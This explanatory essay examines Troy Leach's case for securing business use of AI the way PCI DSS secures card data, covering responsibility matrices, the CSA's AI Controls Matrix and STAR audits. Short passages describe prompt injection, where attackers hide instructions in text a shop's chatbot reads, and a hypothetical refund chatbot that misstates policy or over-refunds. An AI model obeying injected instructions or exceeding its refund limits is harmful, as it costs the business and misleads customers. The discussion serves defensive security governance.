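# Troy Leach on what payment card security standards can teach AI security

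## What did Leach help build in payments, and why apply it to AI?

Troy Leach is a security executive who helped set up the body that writes the payment card industry's data security standard. He now works at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association that publishes security controls for cloud and AI services. He argues that businesses should secure their use of AI much as the card industry came to secure card data, by following common, published requirements instead of each deciding alone what is good enough. He expects much of existing security practice to carry over, and that security people will have to invent the rest.

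Leach's argument is spread across two sets of slides, an interview and some short articles, all from 2023 or later. The slides give headings but few reasons, so some of the links between his remarks are inferences. He talks mainly about ordinary businesses, such as a retailer or a bank, that use someone else's AI and don't want customer data to leak through it. He only briefly discusses whether the most powerful models are safe in themselves.

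### How the card standard works

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is meant for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or whose systems could affect the security of that data, including shops, banks and the processing companies between them. The current edition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has twelve main requirements. Some are technical, such as encrypting card data that crosses public networks. Others concern how an organisation is run, such as letting staff see only the data their jobs need, logging every access, testing the defences regularly and keeping a written security policy. A shop that keeps card numbers, for example, must make them unreadable in storage. It may not keep a card's verification code or PIN once the payment has been through authorisation, even in encrypted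 form.

The PCI Security Standards Council writes PCI DSS and trains the assessors but does not enforce the standard, as it explained in *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013). The card brands enforce it. Five of them (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) founded the Council in September 2006. The standard already existed, and the Council's first act was to issue version 1.1. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), the brands said that common technical rules and audit procedures would cut the cost and delay of compliance, and that all five would recognise the same approved assessors. A shop that took several kinds of card could then follow one set of rules. According to the Council, the five brands own and govern it in equal shares, and each includes PCI DSS in its own compliance programme.

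The duty then passes down a chain of contracts, which Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* describes. Visa's rules bind the banks in its network, including the acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments. The acquirer must make sure that the merchant and the merchant's service providers comply. If the merchant falls short, Visa may charge the acquirer a penalty. The acquirer must pay it and may not tell the merchant that Visa imposed it on the merchant. The merchant's own obligation is therefore to the acquirer, under the agreement that lets the merchant take cards.

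How much proof of compliance a merchant must give depends on how many transactions it handles a year. Large merchants generally bring in a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), whom the Council has approved to judge compliance, while small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The card brands can also relax these checks. Visa, for example, excuses eligible merchants from verifying compliance if at least 75% of their yearly transactions go through chip terminals or certain approved forms of encryption and tokenisation. After a breach, Visa may waive the penalty if investigators find no evidence that the business was out of compliance at the time.

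### Leach's part in it

Leach was working for American Express when the card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council. He helped found it, became the first chair of its Technical Working Group and then joined its staff as one of the earliest employees, according to Terrapinn's *Troy Leach* (2025), a conference biography. The same biography describes him as chief technology officer and chief standards architect, in charge of all standards development "for over 15 years", and credits him with overseeing the creation of the QSA programme. Fifteen years is about his whole time at the Council, and his title changed during that period. He was technical director in 2009 and senior vice president and engagement officer by October 2021, according to the Council's *Troy Leach*. He also testified to Congress on payment security.

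In *The Man Behind The Standard*, a 2009 interview with Integrated Solutions For Retailers, Leach defended the arrangement to retailers who disliked it. He said that between six and seven million merchants had to meet the standard, and that the Council let each card brand decide how they should prove it. He said of the questionnaires that small merchants filled in, "we never see the results". One software seller had called the Council a band of scamsters because it would not certify that a particular product could replace PCI DSS. Leach answered that a good product becomes insecure when someone configures it badly, just as a driver still has to obey the speed limit in a car with every safety feature. He was talking about payment software, but his later advice on AI rests on the same idea, that buying a secure service doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use it securely.

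The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) did for cloud computing some of what the Council did for cards, but without the backing of card brands. Its chief executive, Jim Reavis, took part in a Council session with Leach in October 2021. Leach joined the CSA as an adviser the following March and became chief strategy officer in August 2022, as the CSA announced. In September 2026 the CSA named him executive director of the CSAI Foundation, which it created to work on AI security and safety, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body*. Leach knows more about how security standards are made than most people who write about AI. He also has a stake in the advice he gives, because the CSA offers training and certification, and people who follow his advice will often end up using CSA material.

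### Buoys and old cloud questions

The comparison with AI first appears in a keynote at *QSC Americas 2023*, a conference that the security software company Qualys held in Orlando that November. On one slide of the keynote's deck, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Mariner Guide to Protecting Regulated Data in Cloud and AI*, Leach listed the parts of his background that left him "cautiously optimistic": PCI standards, CSA standards, and being a "scuba diver and water nut". The last item explains the word "Mariner" in the title. In *Navigating Uncharted Technological Waters with Troy Leach* (2023), a Techstrong TV video from the conference, he compared cloud and AI to unexplored ocean, with vast potential and grounds for concern.

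Leach drew his method from the CSA's archives of 2009, when businesses were first working out how to trust computers they did not own. Cloud services come in layers, from bare machines up to finished applications, and the layer a customer buys determines who has to secure what. Leach took the layered model, shared responsibility and the use of control frameworks from that period and compared generative AI with them. The comparison raises the questions of whether a firm is buying a finished AI application or building its own on top of a model, and whether the model is public or private. These are sensible questions for any supplier that will hold a firm's data, and they do not depend on how a language model works.

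PCI DSS assumes that a company can find its card data, which it must do before it can restrict access, make the numbers unreadable or delete what it no longer needs. In the same talk, Leach listed the difficulty of finding the "database" that AI systems pull from, and asked how anyone eliminates parts of a dataset. The 2009 questions help a firm decide what to send to a model, but they are much less useful once a model has trained on the data.

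In the meantime, Leach advised firms to stay "between the buoys", the floats that mark a safe channel for boats. He argued that they should keep within recognised frameworks because these bring consistency to the handling of sensitive data, matter most when the risks are unforeseen, and will help with regulation. The regulation he listed to watch ranged from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which was already in force, to the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation. But Leach also noted "many frameworks currently under development", so a company in late 2023 had to choose among several. Nobody had the authority to tell it which to follow, whereas the card brands could set a single standard for payments because they controlled the payment networks.

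Leach used the keynote to introduce the CSA's own candidate, the AI Safety Initiative. It aimed to write and freely share security practices for AI, starting with generative AI; give customers of any size guidelines and templates; complement government regulation with industry guidance that could change faster; and prepare for much more powerful systems. The CSA formally launched it on 12 December 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners and more than 1,500 expert participants (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Leach did not run the initiative; the CSA had appointed Caleb Sima, a security industry veteran, as chair that July (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). The keynote included an AI controls framework among the planned products, and the CSA published one, the AI Controls Matrix, in July 2025. The partner list looks a little like the card brands of 2006, with the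 biggest firms in the business backing a common set of rules. But the card brands had committed to making others follow their rules, and the launch announcement contains no such commitment from the AI companies.

### What to reuse and what to invent

Leach returned to the subject in a talk to his old colleagues with Son Ho, president of the CSA's Vietnam chapter. Leach and Ho's slides, *Legend of AI and Cloud Security*, are undated, but they probably gave the talk on 20 November 2024. The slides list top cloud threats for 2024, and the PCI Security Standards Council (2024) held its Asia-Pacific meeting in Hanoi on 20 and 21 November that year. The file also belongs to the same series as *Security Is A Continuous Process* (Powell, 2024), a talk on the programme for Wednesday, 20 November.

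Leach and Ho wanted the audience to leave knowing what they could take from established practice and where they "must be pioneers in security and auditing". Most of the detail was about established practice. They presented a comparison of PCI DSS with the CSA's cloud controls that showed no gap or only a partial one for 77%, and a full gap for the other 23%, which they attributed to a difference in focus. This is decent evidence that a cloud provider's existing paperwork can help a merchant with PCI DSS. It is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because the 77% combines full and partial matches and neither PCI DSS nor the CSA's cloud controls is an AI standard.

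The pioneering half has no list of its own, but two questions about AI assistants in payments are the obvious candidates. One is what happens when a chatbot makes up a company policy, and the other is what happens when an employee's assistant has access to everything. PCI DSS answers the second, at least in principle, with its rule that access should follow business need. The first is stranger, because payment terminals don't make up refund policies.

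*Security Do’s, Don’ts and What-Were-They-Thinking Use Cases for AI*, an undated article by Leach, gives retail businesses practical advice. It recommends writing an AI policy, watching for staff who use AI tools the company has not approved, and checking what approved tools can reach. Leach's point is that none of this needs a new theory of AI. He cited an audit of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which about half of the installations had more privileges than the employee should have had, so a worker could ask for everyone's salary. He credited the audit to a cybersecurity firm he did not name, but a similar figure in the Hanoi slides comes from a Microsoft report, so the number is best taken as a rough indication.

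### Is a protocol like PCI DSS?

Leach made the comparison with payments most directly in September 2025, when the PCI Council's communications director interviewed him for its blog. Much of his advice to Malone (2025), in *The AI Exchange*, again extended existing practices. He said a firm should treat an AI system as it would a new vendor in its card environment, and add AI to the security policy that PCI DSS already requires. He did depart from past practice on updates. Companies can apply ordinary software patches automatically, but an update to a model may subtly change its behaviour, so he advised asking each new version a baseline set of questions to see whether the answers had changed.

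Leach then called standardisation "often an unsung hero in security" and gave two examples from AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to reach outside tools and data. A developer puts a small program, called a server, in front of a calendar or a customer database. The server presents the available operations in a standard form, so any application that supports MCP can use them without a purpose-built connection. Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, does a similar job for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. A developer publishes a description of what an agent can do, and other agents can pass it work. Leach expected such protocols to reduce dependence on single vendors and make AI easier to govern. He compared them to PCI DSS, which gives payments a common foundation,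 and said they could speed adoption "while reducing systemic risk for everyone".

The comparison mixes two kinds of standard. MCP and A2A are rules for how systems communicate, while PCI DSS sets out what an organisation must do to protect data. A company could follow MCP fully and still connect an agent to every customer record it holds. If those records included card numbers the agent did not need, the company would be in breach of PCI DSS. In payments, MCP is more like ISO 8583, the message format that card terminals and banks use for requests to authorise a purchase. The industry had ISO 8583 from 1987 and still needed a security standard. Leach recognised the danger earlier in the same interview, when he warned of "over-privileged agents with little governance".

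The comparison partly holds. If agents reach a company's systems through one kind of connection, the company has fewer places to set permissions and keep logs, and an assessor has fewer designs to learn. A shared connection would also make a security standard for agents easier to write. But systemic risk may not fall, since a flaw in a protocol that everyone uses would affect everyone. The Cloud Security Alliance has itself advertised a webinar on the security risks of MCP servers.

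### The laboratory slide

Leach's concerns about AI went beyond chatbots and customer lists. In a 2023 slide about the growth in computing power and training data, and the new capabilities that resulted, he wrote that AI safety would need new practices, "possibly adapted from Bio Lab Safety Levels". Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic had published a scheme for AI based on those levels two months earlier.

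PCI DSS sets a common baseline, and Visa's merchant levels vary only how much proof a business must give. Laboratory levels vary the protection itself, according to how much harm the laboratory's contents could do. Leach did not develop the idea in the talk, but the CSAI Foundation, which he now heads, is drafting controls for catastrophic AI risks as an extension of the AI Controls Matrix and plans to validate them through pilot audits.

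## Who is responsible when a business uses an outside AI service?

Under PCI DSS, a shop that pays another company to handle card data is still responsible for its own compliance. Leach similarly argues that a business buying an AI service should find out and write down which security jobs the provider does, which it must do itself and which they share. In *Tracking the Big Shifts in Cybersecurity*, Leach (2025) called for "clear delineation" of who manages each control in payments, and for continuous checks on vendors.

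### What PCI DSS asks of the shop and its providers

Under Requirement 12.8, the shop must list every provider that receives card data or could affect its security, vet new ones before hiring them, and have a written agreement in which each accepts responsibility for the data it handles. At least once a year, the shop must check whether each provider complies with PCI DSS. It must also record who manages each requirement, for example in a responsibility matrix, a table that assigns every requirement to the provider, the shop or both. The PCI Security Standards Council considers it "inevitable" that, without a shared understanding, each side will assume the other is handling some requirement, which may then go unmet.

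Requirement 12.9 gives providers matching duties. They must accept their responsibility in writing and tell customers, on request, whether they comply. If their service meets a requirement for the customer or could affect the security of card data, they must also explain who is responsible for what.

Leach and Ho point out in their slides that requirement 12.8 of PCI DSS doesn't oblige a shop to use compliant providers. The shop only has to monitor whether they comply. This is a fair paraphrase of the current edition, version 4.0.1. The slides refer to version 4.0, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1* (2024) lists clarifications to these rules and no new requirements.

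The slide doesn't say what happens if the provider doesn't comply. If a shop pays a provider to run its firewall and the provider can't show that it meets the firewall requirements, the shop fails those requirements too, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted by using third-party service* explains. So a shop can satisfy requirement 12.8 while using a provider that doesn't comply, and still fail its assessment because of that provider. The card brands, acquirers and others who run compliance programmes decide whether the provider must have its own assessment.

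A provider that stores only encrypted card data and cannot decrypt it may be able to leave that data out of its own assessment. An AI provider can rarely use this exception, because a hosted model normally has to process unencrypted text.

Appendix A1 adds duties for multi-tenant providers, whose customers share machines, software or databases. These providers must keep their customers' systems apart, test the separation with simulated attacks every six months, give each customer its own logs and help with investigations after a breach. Leach and Ho quoted the appendix on dividing up responsibilities, under the heading "Key is transparency". However, the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* excludes providers that run a single common platform and manage all the access and infrastructure themselves, with customers seeing only their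 own data. Many hosted AI services seem to fit that description. They would still have to meet the rest of PCI DSS where it applied, but might not have to run the six-monthly tests.

### What the 77% figure can show

Leach and Ho offered their mapping between PCI DSS and the CSA's cloud controls as a shortcut for working out who does what. The mapping has 77% matches, some only partial, and 23% full gaps. A shop can use it to interpret the security assessments a cloud provider already has. The slides reasonably present it as one possible source of evidence.

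The slides don't show whether the 23% is a share of CSA controls or of PCI DSS requirements. The CSA has made similar comparisons for its newer catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. In each one, the totals given in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) add up to 247, the number of controls in that catalogue. If the CSA counted the PCI DSS mapping the same way, the 23% is the share of CSA controls that have no match in PCI DSS. A shop preparing for an assessment needs to know what share of PCI DSS requirements the provider's CSA paperwork would cover.

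A full gap may also be harmless. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no counterpart for 104 of the CSA's 247 controls. According to Bregkou, it deliberately leaves 97 of those controls, such as ones for physical security and human resources, to other standards. The CSA still rates its alignment with AIUC-1 as "High", but rates its alignment with the EU AI Act, which has fewer full gaps, as "Moderate". A mapping can help a shop find the relevant page of a provider's paperwork, but it compares two documents and can't show whether the provider does what either requires.

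### The "black box" at Cartes Bancaires

Leach returned to the subject in Europe in 2025, with speakers from Cartes Bancaires, the French domestic card scheme, and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In their slides, *It's Not You, It's Us*, Leach, Kovacs and Tanner contrast an old model, in which customer and provider "point fingers when compliance fails", with a new one of "joint accountability". They attribute the change to Appendix A of PCI DSS, but "joint accountability" slightly overstates the rule and works better as advice on how to get along with a provider. Under Appendix A1, the two sides often share responsibility for a requirement, but each customer must still comply in its own environment.

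The case in the talk was digital card provisioning, which puts a payment card into a phone or an online wallet. Cartes Bancaires runs a platform that connects card-issuing banks, the companies that request tokens (stand-ins for real card numbers) and the service that supplies the tokens. It handles tens of thousands of card enrolments a day. The organisation's business side drove the move to the cloud, which spread operations across several providers and reduced Cartes Bancaires' oversight. One provider's cryptography service, which several customers shared, looked like a "black box". Cartes Bancaires also worried about being locked in to one supplier and exposed to foreign jurisdictions.

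Leach and colleagues recommended fairly ordinary remedies: one-to-one discussions with providers about anything unclear, contract changes, and a responsibility matrix for each service. They also recommended asking whether a provider could meet the customer's continuity requirements, and getting the means to test this. They gave no figures on how well any of these measures worked. The talk also advised making more use of cloud providers' tools, which suited AWS, a seller of cloud services.

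The slides don't mention AI, so applying the case to AI is an inference. It seems reasonable, since a firm that sends customer data to a hosted model also depends on systems it can't inspect. If anything, the AI customer is worse off. A customer of a cryptography service can at least check that its encrypted data decrypts correctly, but a shop has no such simple test for a chatbot, because many different replies may be acceptable and the next version of the model may give others.

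### Five roles in the AI Controls Matrix

The CSA has tried to do for AI what the responsibility matrix does for cards. It launched the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 subject areas, and with guidance that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described as "rooted in principles of shared security responsibility". Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 controls. A column in the spreadsheet shows who owns each control, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles:

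- A cloud service provider runs the infrastructure that hosts the AI system.
- A model provider develops, trains and distributes the model.
- An orchestrated service provider is an intermediary, which supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use.
- An application provider builds the product that people use, such as a chatbot.
- An AI customer uses the result, and must control the risks inside its own organisation.

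One company can have several of these roles. A shop that builds its own chatbot on somebody else's model is both an application provider and an AI customer, with the duties of both. If it buys the same chatbot ready-made, it has only the customer's duties.

The customer still has many responsibilities. The Cloud Security Alliance has written separate guidance for each role. Much of its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is about checking other companies' work by reading their audit reports, confirming that their filters work, and reviewing their contracts every year.

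Leach's advice to retailers, on AI policies, unapproved tools and excessive permissions, focuses on work that a provider can't do for them. He gave two examples to show why every company needs a policy. In the first, an anecdote with no company named, sales teams gave a public model their customer spreadsheets to forecast sales, and the information later reached a competitor who was prompting for potential customers. In the second, a Samsung developer pasted proprietary code into ChatGPT to fix errors. A policy that staff know about could prevent both, and could also keep card data out of public models.

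Leach and Ho advised companies to catch unapproved tools by listing approved models, scanning for anything else, and putting someone in charge of AI and cloud under PCI DSS. The provider of an approved tool cannot know that employees are using a different one. The job of keeping permissions narrow overlaps with a control in the AI Controls Matrix for the security boundaries of agents.

### An illustration: the refund chatbot

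Suppose a shop buys a chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a model that a third company hosts. The chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds. The table takes five controls from the AI Controls Matrix and divides the work among the three companies. The division is an illustration, not the CSA's allocation for such a case.

| Control | Model company | Software firm | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
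| Input validation | Documents the model's known weaknesses | Filters messages that try to manipulate the chatbot | Checks that the filter works with its order system |
| Output validation | Tests the model for unwanted replies | Blocks replies that break the shop's rules | Supplies the refund rules and checks the blocking |
| Agent boundaries | Sets boundaries | Sets boundaries | Sets boundaries |
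| Prompt differentiation | Trains the model to tell instructions from data | Marks which text is which | Asks for evidence that this works |
| Supplier review | Gives evidence to the software firm | Reviews the model company and reports to the shop | Reads the report and spot-checks it |

Prompt differentiation is a control meant to help a shop's language model distinguish the shop's instructions from text that doesn't carry the shop's authority, such as text from a customer or a web page. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in something the model is only supposed to read. Leach said in 2025 that he had heard of successful attacks in which someone tricked a shop's chatbot into taking in a malicious link.

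The gap is in the third row. The CSA gives the same eight steps on agent boundaries to "All Actors", starting with defining each agent's boundaries. Somebody therefore has to decide the largest refund the chatbot may issue, but the guidance doesn't specify who. The shop may assume that the software firm has set a sensible limit, while the firm assumes that the shop has set one in its payment account. The chatbot could then refund £900 on a £30 kettle. The PCI Council expects this mistake when nobody writes down who is responsible for what, and here it can happen even when both companies have read the guidance.

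A rival framework, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, offers a way to close the gap. In its example of an attack that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data, the application developer is responsible for the access controls, and the organisation that deploys the chatbot is responsible for the policies on what it may access. If the same split applied to refunds, the shop would choose the limit and the software firm would build it in. The shop could add this split to its own matrix, much as Leach and colleagues recommended for cloud services.

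The second row has a subtler problem. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that the shop gives refunds after two years, when the limit is 30 days. Nobody has attacked the chatbot, and it hasn't accessed anything it shouldn't. Output validation covers replies that break an organisation's policies, but the shop knows the refund rules, the software firm runs the filter, and the model company may release an update that changes the answers. Leach advises asking each new version a baseline set of questions, which would catch some of these errors if one of the three companies were responsible for asking them.

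Card data can turn up too, since a customer who wants a refund may well type a card number into the chat. When a business receives card data through an unintended channel, PCI DSS lets it either secure the channel under the standard or securely delete the data and take steps to stop people sending more. Deletion is harder if the software firm and the model company have kept copies. The software firm is responsible for managing its own subcontractors, so the shop should at least know whom to call about copies, though it would be better to ask about them before the chatbot goes live.

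### Can a small customer get answers?

One objection is that a matrix records duties without giving a small customer any power to enforce them. Cartes Bancaires could get one-to-one talks with its providers because it is a national card scheme, but a café that pays £30 a month for a chatbot can only accept or decline the terms it is given.

In much of its guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) assumes that the customer has more bargaining power than a café would. It advises customers to write into the contract that the application provider must supply an assurance report before signing and regularly afterwards, and that the customer may audit the report and the evidence behind it. It also suggests negotiating over liability and replacing providers that fall short. The CSA does advise customers to concentrate on the application provider and a few samples of evidence instead of assessing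 every supplier in the chain, but even this is a lot of work for a café.

A provider can answer common questions about responsibility once, in public. PCI DSS lets a provider define the same division of duties for all its customers, so they often don't need to negotiate individually. Leach and colleagues pointed to STAR, the CSA's free public registry, as a quick way to review hundreds of cloud providers' claims about responsibility. A café owner, or more likely the consultant who sets up the café's systems, can compare several providers in an afternoon without meeting any of them.

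This makes it easier for customers to ask, but it doesn't help them much with bargaining, because they can only accept or reject the provider's division of duties. AI providers are also under less pressure than payment providers to publish one at all. A provider that has to comply with PCI DSS must answer its customers under requirement 12.9. Regulators did not require anyone to use the AI Controls Matrix when Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reviewed the first version, and an AI provider outside PCI DSS could decline to answer. Even when a provider supplies evidence, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* asks auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on provider audits.

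A small customer still controls what it connects. If the software firm won't explain how it limits refunds, the shop can let the chatbot look up orders and have staff handle refunds. The shop loses some of the convenience it was paying for, but it doesn't need the provider's agreement.

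## How would anyone check that the controls work?

A responsibility matrix shows which company should carry out a control, but somebody still has to check that the company does. In both payments and AI, checking begins with a questionnaire that a company fills in about itself, and some companies then hire an outside auditor. In 2025, Leach told Malone that the CSA's questionnaires were "much like" the self-assessment questionnaire in PCI DSS.

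### From questionnaire to audit

The PCI DSS questionnaire has only closed questions, and the merchant sends its answers to its acquirer. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) examined the fullest version for merchants, which had 340 questions. An automatic scan from outside could verify only 31 of the answers. Most of the others concerned company policies or what the merchant's software could do, so the acquirer largely had to trust the merchant's honesty and competence.

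A merchant that sells online orders an external scan every three months. A scanning company probes the website remotely for known weaknesses, and the merchant must fix the serious ones to pass. The PCI Council approves scanning companies after testing them on a trial website. For a large merchant, a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) also visits, inspects how the systems are set up, interviews staff and writes a report on compliance.

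The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a similar set of levels in STAR for AI, the alliance's assurance programme for AI services. At Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire about how its service implements the AI Controls Matrix and publishes the answers in the STAR registry. It can then submit them to Valid-AI-ted, an automated check that uses a language model to score them. Level 2 requires an outside audit, which usually extends an existing one, such as an audit for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, its equivalent for AI.

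Level 2 was less demanding when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched the programme that October. A provider needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment scored by Valid-AI-ted. An outside auditor had therefore checked how the company managed AI, but not necessarily each of the CSA's own controls. Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted certificates by then, and Zendesk was the first to add the questionnaire. The CSA now says the ISO/IEC 42001 route also covers the extra controls.

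| Check | Who does it | Who pays | Who approves the checker | What the public sees | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI questionnaire | Merchant | Merchant | Nobody | Usually nothing | The acquirer can demand fixes or close the account |
| PCI external scan | Scanning company | Merchant | PCI Council | Usually nothing | The merchant fixes the flaws and orders another scan |
| PCI assessor's report | QSA | Merchant | PCI Council | Usually nothing | The acquirer can demand fixes or close the account |
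| STAR for AI Level 1 | Provider | Provider | Nobody | The answers | No listing |
| Valid-AI-ted | Language model | Free to CSA members; $595 for others at its 2025 launch | The CSA runs it | A badge, but not the score | The provider can revise its answers and try again |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Outside auditor | Provider | For ISO certificates, usually a national accreditation body | A listing and a badge | No Level 2 listing |

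The CSA's system is more open, since a café owner can read an AI provider's answers but a shopper can't normally read a shop's PCI DSS questionnaire. If a provider fails, the CSA can only withhold a listing, which is a much weaker penalty than an acquirer's power to stop a merchant taking cards. In both systems, the company being examined pays the examiner. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning company might make more money by being lenient, since customers may leave if it keeps giving them failing results.

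### AI as a checker of documents

Leach told Malone that Valid-AI-ted helps make registry entries "as accurate and reliable as possible". The CSA first launched the tool for cloud providers, as Knowles (2025) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*. It scores each answer and sends the provider a private report on what to improve. Members can resubmit as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times.

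The scoring tool should produce better forms, because a provider that has written "we follow best practice" will probably have to explain what it does. But the tool scores what the provider has written, so a provider can raise its score by describing a control more fully without changing it, or by describing one it doesn't have. Software firms can also license the scoring rubric and the prompts, which makes the scoring easier to understand and easier to write for. The public registry gives some protection, because a customer or a former employee can read a false answer and challenge it.

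Leach also hopes that AI will check compliance all year round. He told Malone that it could continuously validate a company's documents and flag changes, replacing long interviews and manual reviews of data-flow diagrams, which show where card data goes. If an engineer added a database in March and forgot to update the diagram, software could catch the omission the same day, whereas a QSA might not find it until November. But the software would need access to the live systems. If it read only documents, it might compare an outdated diagram with an equally outdated policy and find no problem.

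Leach had worried about lapses between audits for years. As the Council's chief technology officer, he told Goodspeed (2018), in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, that companies should treat most of PCI DSS as demonstrating an ongoing process. His first suggestion was to reduce what merchants had to protect, by not storing card data they didn't need and by encrypting the rest from the payment terminal onwards. This is still the better advice for a small shop, because nobody has to check how well it protects data it never had.

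The PCI Security Standards Council is more cautious about AI than Leach is. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), guidance it issued six months before his interview, treats AI as a tool, not an assessor. With the client's consent, an assessor may use AI to read policies and logs, draft working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for the report. AI may not decide whether a company meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements or carry out an on-site inspection. If the company uses its own AI to monitor compliance, the assessor cannot rely on the result and must still take samples and interview people.

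So Leach's year-round checker could help a merchant prepare for an assessment, but the QSA would have to repeat some of its work. Repeating the work is expensive, and accuracy will become a weaker reason to require it as models improve. The Council's other reason is that it can hold an assessor responsible for a bad report, but not a piece of software. The CSA awards its Valid-AI-ted badge based on an automated score, which is reasonable for a self-assessment as long as customers don't mistake the badge for an audit.

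### The record in payments

In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, which had been found compliant with PCI DSS. Lawrence Zelvin, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, later confirmed to Congress that no known antivirus software could detect the program they used, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting Consumer Information* (2015). He explained that most detection systems look for the signatures of known attacks, and the thieves had modified a standard attack.

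A control can be in place and not work. An assessor could have confirmed that every till at Target had up-to-date antivirus software, and the thieves would still have stolen the card data. But Rahaman and colleagues attribute the leak to insecure practices inside Target's network. If they are right, either the assessment missed something or Target's security weakened afterwards, and the finding of compliance doesn't show which.

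Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies more directly. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws and ordered scans from six companies, four of which had the Council's approval. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the shop should not have passed until 26 of those were fixed. After each scan the researchers fixed only what the scanning company insisted on, then ordered another.

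All six companies eventually passed the shop with serious flaws still in it. The best, an approved company, detected 21 of the 29 and left seven in place, all of which the shop should have had to fix. Two other approved companies, which shared a scanning system, left 18. No scanner detected that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. That should have meant automatic failure, but only two required the researchers to close it.

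The researchers then looked for 17 flaws on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a gentler scan to avoid disrupting them. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of the sites. The most common, on 63%, was the lack of an integrity check on code loaded from elsewhere, but 43% of the sites had two or more must-fix flaws and so would have had at least one even without counting it. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because acquirers require it, but did not check their certificates. Some sites may never have sent in a passing scan, in which case the acquirers were also at fault.

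The study dates from 2019, covers only a few scanners and doesn't test QSAs, who can see much more. But the approved scanners had already passed the Council's own test. The Council told the researchers that it keeps changing its test websites so that scanning companies can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes scanners after customers complain. Somebody could test STAR for AI the same way, by building a chatbot with known faults and seeing which auditors pass it.

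Even an accurate assessment goes out of date. Some companies have an interim check several months before their yearly assessment, and Verizon, whose security business includes QSAs, collects the results. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment, but only 14.3% met every requirement in 2023, compared with 55.4% in 2016, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. The years around 2016 may have been unusually good, since the trade publication Digital Transactions reported in 2015 that 80% of companies failed the interim check.

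The 2023 figure is less alarming than it looks. A company can fail by missing one control out of hundreds, and on average only 4.5% of the controls were missing. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to a new version of PCI DSS. The sample isn't random, and it seems to be small, since the percentages fit a group of just over 60 companies, of which 14.3% would be nine. It is more worrying that in every year from 2014 to 2023 companies were worst at keeping up regular security testing, the requirement most likely to reveal lapses in the others.

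Defenders of PCI DSS reply that companies that suffer breaches have usually let their compliance lapse. In 2017 Verizon reported that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. An earlier Verizon study reported only that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant, according to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010).

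This is evidence for PCI DSS, but it is hard to know how strong it is. If few companies are fully compliant at any given moment, few breached companies will be, even if compliance makes no difference. A random group of ten companies would contain no fully compliant ones about one time in five at the 2023 compliance rate, but only about one time in 3,000 at the 2016 rate. Verizon's finding was therefore fairly strong evidence in 2017, if breached companies otherwise resembled the ones in its sample, but the same finding would be much weaker evidence now.

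Investigators also know that something went wrong, and they probably search a breached company harder than a QSA does on a routine visit, so they are more likely to find a missing control. A fair test would need equally thorough searches of similar companies that had not been breached. Leach told Goodspeed that the Council's standards protect data "when implemented and maintained properly". That is probably true, but it allows defenders of the standards to blame almost any breach on the company.

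### When the answers change

A chatbot is less predictable than a firewall rule, which should block the same connections tomorrow as it does today unless somebody changes it. Leach told Malone that generative AI is probabilistic and may produce unexpected outputs. He said some chatbots in payments had already failed because customers came up with questions that led the chatbots away from company policy. The refund chatbot in the earlier example might give an assessor the correct 30-day limit, then tell the next customer that the limit is two years. An update to the model could make that mistake more common.

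Leach's baseline questions are meant to catch such changes. The shop might write 50 questions about refunds, record what counts as a good answer to each, and compare the old version's answers with the new one's. The test would catch a new version that had stopped applying the 30-day limit or started refusing valid claims. The shop can run it with little effort and without knowing how the model works.

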